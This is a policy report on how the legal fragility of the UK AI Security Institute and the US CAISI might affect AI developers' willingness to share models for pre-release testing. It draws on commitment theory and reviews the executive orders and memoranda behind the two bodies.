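# How the legal fragility of government AI evaluation bodies affects developer cooperation

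## What government AI evaluation bodies do and what they rest on in law

Government AI evaluation bodies are teams of technical specialists in national governments who test the most capable AI models and advise ministers and officials on what those models can do. Two of the best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both date from November 2023 and test unreleased models. Neither has its own statute or the power to order a company to hand over a model, so they need the developer's consent to access an unreleased one.

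### Testing a model before its release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The category has never had a clear boundary. The UK government acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the term was contested and adopted a working definition, "the cutting edge of technological advancement in AI". In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 relies on a secret benchmark to determine which models qualify. The National Security Agency will run new models against that benchmark and tell developers the result "as appropriate", according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

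In a pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it, but the evaluation is not a licence. The UK government defined evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties, with no pass or fail, and said its institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

Governments had several reasons to test AI models that companies were already testing. In 2023, firms ran most evaluations of their frontier models internally, to no common standard, and outsiders could not check the results. Only people with very sensitive knowledge can judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would work, and the UK government argued that only governments could run such tests. Ministers also wanted early warning, and the institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise". The case for testing before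 release is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the developer cannot recall them afterwards.

Developers give testers different levels of access. Ordinary access means early use of the chat window or programming interface that customers will get. As safeguards, developers train frontier models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters to block whatever gets past the training. A tester who asks for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal learns that the safeguard held once, but little about what the model could do for someone who got round it. Testers therefore also want versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers "frequently" supply these to CAISI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards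 agency that houses the centre.

Besides access to the model, companies can give evaluators staff time and internal documents about how they trained and tested it. The AI Security Institute says its close work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". In 2023 the UK government planned for companies to share their expertise, possibly by seconding employees to the institute, so that the institute's knowledge would keep up with the field.

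### The two institutes

UK AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, through testing and research on remedies. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023. That November, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute by publishing a policy paper. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the new Labour government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said its work "won't change", but the same press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Biased outputs had been among the institute's evaluation priorities in 2023.

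CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it as the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, to help the department carry out its duties under the order. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would be renamed CAISI, with a narrower role. Under the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems.

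The American body has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Probably because of that order, the centre now has a new title on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The tasks listed there match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The May 2026 agreements and the evaluations from the year before the change use the name CAISI, which remains the clearer label for the whole period.

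### Who can undo what

A body's legal basis is the statute, executive order, or ministerial or departmental decision under which it operates. Its access to models may depend on a separate voluntary agreement, a signed arrangement that also covers joint research and that the developer can leave. Legal bases and voluntary agreements differ most in who can end them.

| Foundation | Who can undo it | How fast |
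|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature; in the US, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto | Usually months or years |
| Executive order (US) | The president who signed it, or any later president | The same day |
| Departmental decision | The minister or secretary in charge, or a successor | The same day |
| Voluntary agreement | The developer or the government body | As soon as the agreement's own terms allow |

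UK AISI rests only on a departmental decision. CAISI initially rested on both a presidential order, which set its duties, and a Commerce Department decision, which created the institute. President Trump revoked the order, which Biden had issued, on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says Biden's AI policies were removed "immediately upon returning to office". The institute stayed open under the department's original decision, and the department made a second decision four and a half months later to rename and redirect it. NIST writes that Lutnick "re-established" the body.

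Legal fragility is how easily a government can close, rename, redirect or sideline a body without passing a law. Both institutes are fragile in this sense, though both have survived a change of the party in power. Two changes reported at the US centre in the autumn of 2026 required no vote in Congress. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it prominence and perhaps money.

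In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to codify CAISI, which means writing the body and its duties into a statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make closure slower and more public. It would do less to prevent hollowing out, which means removing a body's staff, money or influence while it still legally exists. A law can require an office to exist without specifying how many scientists work there or whether senior officials read their reports.

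### Existence, money and the power to compel

Arguments about strengthening the institutes tend to conflate a legal right to exist, funding, and a legal right to demand models or information. When the US institute changed its name in 2025, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged lawmakers to give it "sufficient resources and authority" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). "Authority" there could mean a statute establishing the institute or a right to demand models, which are very different things.

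In the United States, an authorisation is the law that permits a body to exist and spend, and an appropriation is the separate law that gives it money. Congress can authorise an office but give it little or no money. It can also fund a unit that no authorising statute names, as it has done with CAISI through its parent agency's budget. In Britain, the institute is funded through its department. In 2023 the UK government promised to maintain the Taskforce's level of annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show a continued need for it. This is a ministerial undertaking that a later minister can drop.

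An agency can have a secure basis in statute without having the power to compel developers, as NIST does. Congress founded NIST in 1901, under another name, and it has had a secure place in statute ever since. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added AI to its duties through a new section in the part of the US Code that governs NIST, according to CounselStack's copy of the Code. That section has NIST develop voluntary standards and a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, but gives it no right to demand a model from anyone. If Congress codified CAISI on the same pattern, the centre would be much harder to abolish, but developers could still decline to take part.

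### Five measures of developer cooperation

"Cooperation" is too broad a term to test against evidence. It covers both a company that shows a government a finished product two days before launch and one that shares a model without safeguards months ahead, then fixes what the testers find. Developer cooperation has at least five parts, and each can increase or decrease independently.

Breadth, meaning which developers share, is hard to measure. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships, and NIST put its completed evaluations at more than 40. That total mixes tests before release with tests after it, and an evaluation does not always mean the developer cooperated. CAISI has assessed open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, which anyone can download without asking the developer. The share of frontier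 developers that cooperate also depends on who counts as one, and the test for that under the 2026 order is secret. The White House had not released the wider testing framework either when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

Timing is how early a developer starts sharing a model. "Testing" in a press release can mean access during training, some weeks before launch, or on launch day, and only the earlier kinds leave the developer time to change the product. CAISI has evaluated models that were still unreleased when NIST published its count, so at least some access comes early.

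Depth is how much access the developer gives, which can range from the ordinary interface to versions without safeguards, internal documents and its engineers' time. It also covers where testing can happen. The 2026 agreements allow work in classified settings, which matters for weapons-related questions that testers could not safely put to a model on a company's own servers.

Publication covers what the government may tell the public after an evaluation, and either the government or the developer can block it. ABC News reports that in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The article does not attribute the stop to a developer's refusal. NIST has still published other material, including a draft guide, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI help improves what people can do.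 A gap in publication is evidence about developers only if it is clear who asked for it. Publication may also limit how deeply the government can test, since a company could be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if it knows the results will stay private.

Follow-through is whether anyone acts on the findings, and it is the hardest of the five to observe. The UK government hoped in 2023 that companies would act where governments identified risks. The AI Security Institute now says its access enables it to "support their safety-related decisions", which leaves open how often a decision changed. Even when a developer delays a launch after an outside test, it may have had its own reasons.

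### Sharing and expertise

Bodies built this way raise two questions. The first is whether a developer shares less, on any of these five measures, with a body that a minister could close or redirect by announcement than with one backed by statute. The second is whether such a body can retain its expertise. People learn to test frontier models largely by doing it, on systems that few others have seen, and their knowledge can leave with them. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill to codify CAISI, has argued for continuity of the institution itself. Obernolte told a hearing, as MeriTalk reported, that it is "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" and that the government needs a body with a long-term mission. Obernolte also observed that the American institute had kept many of the same functions under both administrations.

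An institute could keep all its agreements but lose the staff who can use them. It could also keep its staff while developers begin to send models later and with the safeguards on.

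## Why a body's legal basis might change what developers share

Economists and political scientists developed most of the relevant theory long before governments began testing AI models, largely by studying royal debt and American regulatory agencies. Their work gives reasons to expect developers to share less with a body that a minister can close by announcement, but it also provides much of the argument against that expectation.

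### Promises a government can revise

A developer that gives a government early access to a model relies on officials' promises to keep its secrets and to use the findings for the stated purpose. It also assumes that the officials will still be there to test next year's model. Economists call a promise a credible commitment when the other side has good reason to think it will be kept, usually because breaking it would be difficult or would harm whoever made it.

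*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) applies the idea to seventeenth-century borrowing by the English Crown. It argues that a rule's effects depend on how easily the ruler can revise it, because people who think the ruler may change the terms expect a lower return and invest less from the start. Lenders had good reason to distrust the early Stuart kings. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed the consent of Parliament, which represented the wealthy, to alter its agreements. Government borrowing then rose more than tenfold in nine years.

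A ruler could earn the same trust just by keeping promises for long enough, but North and Weingast say that this has seldom worked. A ruler who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay, but that reason weakens in wartime, when survival matters more than future loans. It also weakens when another source of money appears. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. A government that tests AI models could face similar temptations. In a security emergency, it might value a company's secrets above the company's goodwill, and if several other developers were willing to share, losing one company's cooperation would matter less.

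Historians dispute how much the events of 1688 prove. According to *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), critics object that the most important reforms came gradually before the Revolution, and that interest rates on government debt did not fall sharply after it. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving more actors a veto can make a government's promises more credible, but that this depends on how partisan interests are structured. By the same logic, a statute protects a testing body only if someone who can block its repeal wants to keep it.

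The comparison with lending is also limited, because a lender has handed over the money, while a developer keeps its model and can usually cut off access. The developer cannot recover what it spent on setting up access or take back what officials have already learned, so the theory applies mainly to that spending and that information.

### Agencies that outlast their founders

A politician who creates an agency faces a similar difficulty, because a rival may soon be in charge of it. The political scientist Terry Moe observed that a winning group "does not own what it creates" (quoted in de Figueiredo, 2001, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*). The group therefore builds in protections, such as a detailed mandate, a professional staff who will defend their own independence, and limits on political oversight. It writes these protections into a statute because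 laws are hard to repeal in the United States, where many actors can block new legislation.

Horn (1995), in *The Political Economy of Public Administration*, describes such a statute as part of a bargain. Legislators often get their benefits sooner than their constituents do, so constituents who look ahead want some assurance that the deal will last. Developers are in much the same position, because ministers can take credit for a testing agreement the day they announce it, while part of the developer's return arrives over years. *Murray Horn Revisited*, a review of Horn's theory, distinguishes doubt about whether a law will last from doubt about whether officials will administer it as intended. Establishing a testing body in statute would do more to reduce the first doubt than the second, since a government can weaken the body without repealing the law.

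The protection is also weaker in Britain. De Figueiredo reports Moe and Caldwell's point that in a parliamentary system, one party usually controls both the government and the legislature, so it can repeal a law about as easily as it passed one. If they are right, a statute would add less security to UK AISI than to CAISI.

The statutory rules that protect an agency from later politicians also restrict the agency itself. Opponents also influence the drafting. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on Moe's 1989 chapter, they press for procedures that let them delay the agency and for structures that let politicians interfere with it. A testing body with a rigid mandate might last for decades but be slow to adopt the tests that a new kind of model requires.

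Agencies can also survive without much legal protection. In de Figueiredo's model, two groups compete for power over many rounds, and each can dismantle the other's agencies or leave them intact. A group that expects to lose office some day has a reason to leave its rival's agencies intact, so that the rival will later do the same. If the gains from cooperating are large enough, uncertainty about who will win the next election makes this restraint more likely, whereas Moe's argument suggested the opposite. A body with no statute may therefore be more likely to survive than its legal status suggests.

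### Cooperation in the shadow of the law

Credible commitment mostly concerns a body's right to exist. Political scientists have a separate theory for the power to compel, called the "shadow of hierarchy". It holds that firms voluntarily do things no law yet requires because they expect the state to legislate if they do not. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Heritier and Eckert, 2008) examined self-regulation by European industry. Frontier AI is technically complex, and the paper notes that in such areas political actors increasingly rely on private ones to shape policy.

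John Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes regulation as a pyramid. A regulator begins with persuasion. If a firm refuses to comply, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty and finally the loss of the firm's licence, and it relents once the firm cooperates. In this theory, persuasion is usually enough because firms know how far the regulator can go. A regulator that can only close a firm down does worse, since everyone knows it will rarely do so. Braithwaite drew on a survey of 96 Australian agencies, in which one group, including the Reserve Bank, had enormous powers and almost never used them. He acknowledged that the data could not show whether those agencies got better results than the others, so the survey suggests the theory but does not confirm it.

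UK AISI and CAISI have only the bottom layer of this pyramid. Any tougher step would have to come from a legislature or another part of government, so a developer can take the threat of regulation seriously while doubting that the testing body will last. But a credible threat does not always work. Meyer studied the intermodal transport industry, which moves freight by road, rail and water in combination. Firms there thought it very credible that the European Commission would legislate, and public bodies had considerable control over the process, yet the threat did not have the predicted effect.

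### Four routes from fragility to less sharing

None of these authors was writing about AI testing, but their arguments suggest four ways that legal fragility could lead a developer to share less.

The simplest reason is that the developer's spending on setting up access may be wasted. Ordinary access costs a developer almost nothing, but deep access can require engineers' time, a secure facility and a specially prepared model. If the government closes the body a year later, the developer loses any of that spending it cannot reuse. A developer worried about this would probably still offer ordinary access but put off deep access.

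Sharing secrets raises a different worry, because they stay on file after the officials who first received them leave. A tester may learn how to get round a model's safeguards or how the company trained it. If a minister then merges the body into a department with another purpose, the files may pass to people the developer never chose to trust. A confidentiality clause helps only if it also binds that department. This is Moe's point about ownership from the developer's side, and it applies even if the body never closes.

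A developer may also fear that politicians will use the findings against it. A report that one company's model is unusually good at cyberattacks would help its competitors and any minister who wanted to punish the company. If a minister can redirect the body without new legislation, its scientists have less protection when they refuse to slant or suppress a result. Political influence would also make good results less valuable, since customers will trust a favourable report only if they believe the body would have published a bad one. A developer worried about this might insist on a say over publication, or withhold the model versions most likely to produce alarming results.

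Finally, legal fragility could reduce sharing by causing staff to leave. A company may trust the institution less than it trusts a few testers whom it has seen handle sensitive material well. If those testers leave because their jobs look insecure, the company has to build trust with their replacements. This effect depends on fragility causing the departures and the departures reducing sharing, and neither is certain. Testers may leave for better pay even if the body has a secure legal basis, since a statute does not by itself raise salaries.

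### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how insecure a testing body would have to be before wasted set-up costs alone deterred a developer. The developer pays 25 once to build secure access for the body. It gains 10 in each year that the body exists, from expert findings and a better reputation. It values a gain next year at 0.9 times the same gain now, and the body has a chance *s* of surviving from each year to the next.

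The first year's gain is 10. The second year's gain is worth 10 × 0.9*s*, because it comes later and may not come at all, and the third year's is worth 10 × (0.9*s*)². The series adds up to 10/(1 − 0.9*s*), and the developer shares if this total exceeds 25.

| Yearly chance of survival (*s*) | Average life of the body | Expected gain | Gain after the cost of 25 | Does the developer share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
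| 0.95 | 20 years | about 69 | about 44 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 4 years | about 31 | about 6 | Yes |
| 2/3 | 3 years | 25 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 2 years | about 18 | about −7 | No |

The threshold is *s* = 2/3, so fragility stops the sharing only when the developer expects the body to last less than about three years on average. A body certain to last for ever would be worth 100 to the developer. A 5 per cent yearly risk of closure removes nearly a third of that value but does not change the decision. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of sharing. At a cost of 10 or less, the developer shares however fragile the body is, because the first year's benefit covers the cost. At a cost of 60, it shares only if the body's yearly chance of survival is at least about 0.93. Legal fragility should therefore affect deep access, which costs more, well before it affects ordinary access.

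Worry about secrets makes the developer more cautious. Suppose it also loses 20 when the body ends, because its information passes to people it does not trust. The expected gain becomes (10 − 18(1 − *s*))/(1 − 0.9*s*), where 18 is the loss of 20 discounted by one year. The threshold rises from 0.67 to about 0.81, so a body with a survival chance of 0.75 no longer gets access. Fear of political use would work similarly, by lowering the yearly gain or adding a loss.

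The relevant value of *s* is the developer's own estimate, which may differ from the historical survival rate of government agencies. That estimate may also change over time. If the risk is concentrated in the months after an election, a developer could safely begin a short project soon after a new government has confirmed the body's future.

### Why fragility might make little difference

The example assumes that the gains arrive evenly over the years and that the whole cost is lost if the body closes. Both assumptions may be wrong. A company about to release a model needs to know whether the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and that answer is valuable even if the body closes the next year. The company's own safety team, or another government, might also use the secure facility. If 10 of the 25 pays for things that the company can use elsewhere, the threshold falls from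 0.67 to 0.37. An extra gain of 10 in the first year has the same effect.

Refusing to share may also harm a developer, which the example ignores. If refusal makes burdensome regulation more likely, with an expected loss of 10, a developer facing a body with *s* = 0.5 would lose 7 by sharing and 10 by refusing, so it shares. This argument is weakened by the fact that regulation would affect the whole industry, while each company bears the losses from its own sharing and so is tempted to leave cooperation to the others. Braithwaite observes that industry associations often press individual firms to cooperate for this reason. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each also knows that its own refusal would be noticeable.

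Permanence could even put developers off. In the example, the yearly gain stays at 10 however secure the body is, but a company may see a permanent testing office as the beginnings of a regulator, and its test results as future evidence. If that prospect cuts the yearly gain to 3, a body with *s* = 0.95 is worth only about 21 and does not get access, while a body with *s* = 0.75 that seems harmless is worth about 31 and does. The evidence on whether agencies grow in this way is mixed. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, finds that they do not seem to pursue wider jurisdiction systematically, and notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency once insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases. But Gersen also recalls that the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco as a drug, then claimed that it could, a precedent that a cautious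 company lawyer would keep in mind.

Finally, engineers may speak more freely to people who cannot punish them. The example assumes that the body's powers do not affect the yearly gain. If frank conversation raises that gain to 15, a body with *s* = 0.5 is worth about 27 and gets its access. Braithwaite gives this view some support, arguing that heavy reliance on punishment destroys the goodwill of firms that want to behave responsibly, and that regulators must rely mainly on persuasion where technology changes faster than the rules. But under the same theory, firms motivated by profit will exploit a regulator that can only persuade. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, also writes that a legitimate tax authority can win compliance in most cases without coercion, though taxpayers know that it has coercive powers. Neither institute has such powers, so the tax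 case only partly supports trusting a body that cannot compel cooperation.

### Where the predictions differ

The argument that fragility deters sharing and the replies to it make different predictions, some of which outsiders can check.

| Event or comparison | If fragility deters sharing | If it makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| A government revokes a body's founding order or changes its role, but its testers stay | Developers delay or reduce deep access, while ordinary access continues | Existing partners carry on much as before |
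| An election approaches that could end the body | Developers postpone projects with high set-up costs | Sharing follows the dates of model releases |
| A legislature codifies the body without a power to compel | Access becomes deeper and earlier | Little changes, or developers pull back from a likely regulator |
| The threat of regulation fades, but the body is as secure as before | Little changes | Sharing falls, if developers were trying to forestall a law |
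| Testers resign | Resignations follow legal and political shocks | Resignations follow the pay gap with industry |
| Some developers share more than others | Companies on bad terms with the government share least | Companies that most need the body's expertise share most |

Publicly announced agreements are weak evidence for either side. They show the breadth of cooperation, which requires little of developers, but give much less information about its depth or timing, where the damage should appear if the theory is right. A developer that decided against building secure access would also have no reason to announce that decision.

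These events usually happen together. A new government may make the testing body less secure and regulation less likely in the same week. If developers then shared less, both credible commitment and the shadow of hierarchy could explain it. If they shared as much as before or more, neither theory would explain it well, and the more likely reason would be that they find the tests immediately useful.

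## What the executive orders and testing agreements say

No executive order or published agreement has legally required developers to give their models to CAISI or UK AISI. President Biden's 2023 order did require developers to report on models, but President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. The other documents record voluntary commitments, and the US government has kept many of their terms secret.

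### Compulsory reports under the 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Secretary to require certain companies to report to the government "on an ongoing basis". They had to disclose their training plans, who held a model's weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities.

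The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Adding safeguards did not take a model outside the definition.

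Companies ran the red-team tests themselves, and NIST was to write guidance on how to run them. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. A company could therefore comply fully without giving government testers access to its model, and the institute needed a separate agreement to run its own tests.

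The order required the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that the order went beyond the act, which earlier presidents had used for tangible supply and production crises. But section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information needed to administer it, and the Commerce Department has long used that section to survey defence suppliers. It is less clear whether the section also covers continuing reports on commercial AI models, and the order was revoked before that question was settled.

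Section 705 also bars officials from publishing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. Wilful disclosure is a crime. These protections cover only information obtained under that section, so they do not protect a developer that shares a model voluntarily.

### Why the institute outlived the order

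The order's provisions on AI testing assigned work to the Commerce Secretary, the director of NIST and the Energy Department, but did not mention an AI safety institute. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the institute as "established following" the order, which is consistent with the Commerce Department creating the office itself to handle the new work.

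The department could have done so without the order. The 2020 AI act had already assigned NIST its work on voluntary standards, and an older provision of NIST's statute lets the agency sign contracts and cooperative research arrangements.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The instruction to collect reports lapsed, but the institute stayed open. The agreements it had signed with developers five months earlier did not depend on the order for their legal force either. NIST had described the planned evaluations as "building on" the order, which explains the policy behind them but gives no legal power.

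The compulsory reporting duty therefore ended while the voluntary agreements continued. A statute authorized the duty, but only a presidential instruction imposed it, and the next president could withdraw that instruction in a day. A power to compel developers can be just as fragile as the body that might use it. The revocation formally changed little for a developer with an agreement, since its government partner still existed.

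### The American testing agreements

The institute's first agreements, announced on 29 August 2024, were memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST published a summary but withheld the documents. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's summary does not address whether they are binding.

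NIST again published only a summary of the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two announcements allow a partial comparison.

| Term | August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic | May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Yes, to "major new models" | Yes |
| Access after release | Yes | Yes |
| Versions with reduced safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply them |
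| Who may take part in testing | The institute | CAISI and evaluators from across government |
| Testing in classified settings | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Days of access before launch | Not public | Not public |
| How a party leaves | Not public | Not public |
| Confidentiality and control of publication | Not public | Not public |

The bottom three rows matter most to the question of fragility, because a developer's exposure depends on what happens to its information once an agreement ends. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agreements address this at all. The entry on safeguards is also weaker than it looks, because NIST was describing what developers often do, not necessarily what they have promised.

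According to NIST, the parties had "renegotiated" the earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed or who had asked for the changes. Developers had agreed to AI safety research under one administration, and within two years they were working under terms revised to reflect another's priorities. North and Weingast's lenders feared this kind of revision from the Crown, although a developer that disliked the new terms could presumably have walked away.

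The involvement of other agencies could also affect what developers share. Their officials may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. A company that trusts a few testers at NIST may know much less about these officials.

The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and the link later led to CAISI's own site. NIST had also emailed the announcement, and that copy survives. The removal is not evidence that anyone cancelled the agreements.

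### The 2026 order and the National Security Agency

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after that announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a second route to pre-release testing. The NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

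Their first task was to develop the secret benchmark. It measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA's director uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A model that was unusually good at biology but poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the scheme. The director of NIST consults on setting up the benchmark, but the order does not list NIST among those the NSA must consult before designating a model. The order does not mention CAISI, although the Commerce Secretary had named it a year earlier as industry's main point of contact for testing.

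The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model in development is covered and, if so, give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners are outside organisations that get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline of the order had a 90-day window and calls the final version more favourable to industry.

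Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under this order, but it does not bind Congress, and a later president could replace the order. Under the shadow-of-hierarchy theory, such a clause should weaken one reason for developers to cooperate, because it makes the threat of regulation less credible while the order stands.

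Some lawyers and commentators doubt that the scheme will feel voluntary. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes the order as voluntary "in form" but with significant institutional machinery behind it. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the government gains a say in who receives a covered model early, a commercial decision that companies used to make alone. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Within weeks of the order's signing, the White House put public pressure on Meta, which had not yet signed an agreement, to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

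Outsiders cannot settle the argument by reading the framework, because many of its details are confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). An official announced in August that the administration had completed it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In September, Semafor reported that organisations on the left and the right had signed a letter asking for its release (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI's access could depend on terms set in Washington.

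At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), so it mainly concerns how companies supervise themselves.

### The British commitments

The UK has published more of its documents in full, and their wording is cautious. The first are two UK government accounts of the same session at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The chair's summary says that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from the session itself, is weaker. In it, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, "recognised the importance" of working with governments on tests, and the participants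 expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. No company committed to supplying a particular model by a particular date.

The statement also gave governments a role in ensuring that outside bodies evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the ten companies are American, so this wording gave Britain a weak claim to test their models first. The statement still preserved the responsibilities of countries where companies deploy the models, and governments planned to share test results with those countries when it was safe to do so.

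In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent, published memoranda with three developers. Each sets out a broad partnership that covers AI security along with subjects such as public services and scientific research. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) appeared on 14 February, the day Kyle renamed the institute. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December.

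| Developer | What the memorandum offers UK AISI | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The two sides "will continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks | None stated |
| OpenAI | Cooperation "may include" a larger partnership and a new programme for sharing technical information | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Priority technical access" to frontier models and a fuller exchange of technical information | 36 months |

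Only the Google DeepMind memorandum mentions access to frontier models, and none of the three guarantees access before release. Google DeepMind had been testing its most capable models with the institute since November 2023, two years before the memorandum (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). On the same day as that memorandum, the company and the institute announced a separate research memorandum, which covers joint publications and shared access to data and ideas (UK AI Security Institute, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*).

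All three DSIT memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding" and "without prejudice" to binding agreements. The second phrase allows for enforceable contracts, for example on secrecy, that the government has not published. So a developer can probably stop supplying models whenever it likes, but the institute may still owe the developer binding duties over what the developer has already shared.

The parties to the Google DeepMind memorandum are the Secretary of State, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC. If a minister closed UK AISI, the memorandum would still have both parties, but the body due to receive the promised access would no longer exist. The memorandum also states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for government contracts. This partly addresses the fear that a government might punish a company for how it cooperates, but the assurance is no more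 binding than the rest of the memorandum.

British ministers have said little about how the memoranda work in practice. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received pre-release access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

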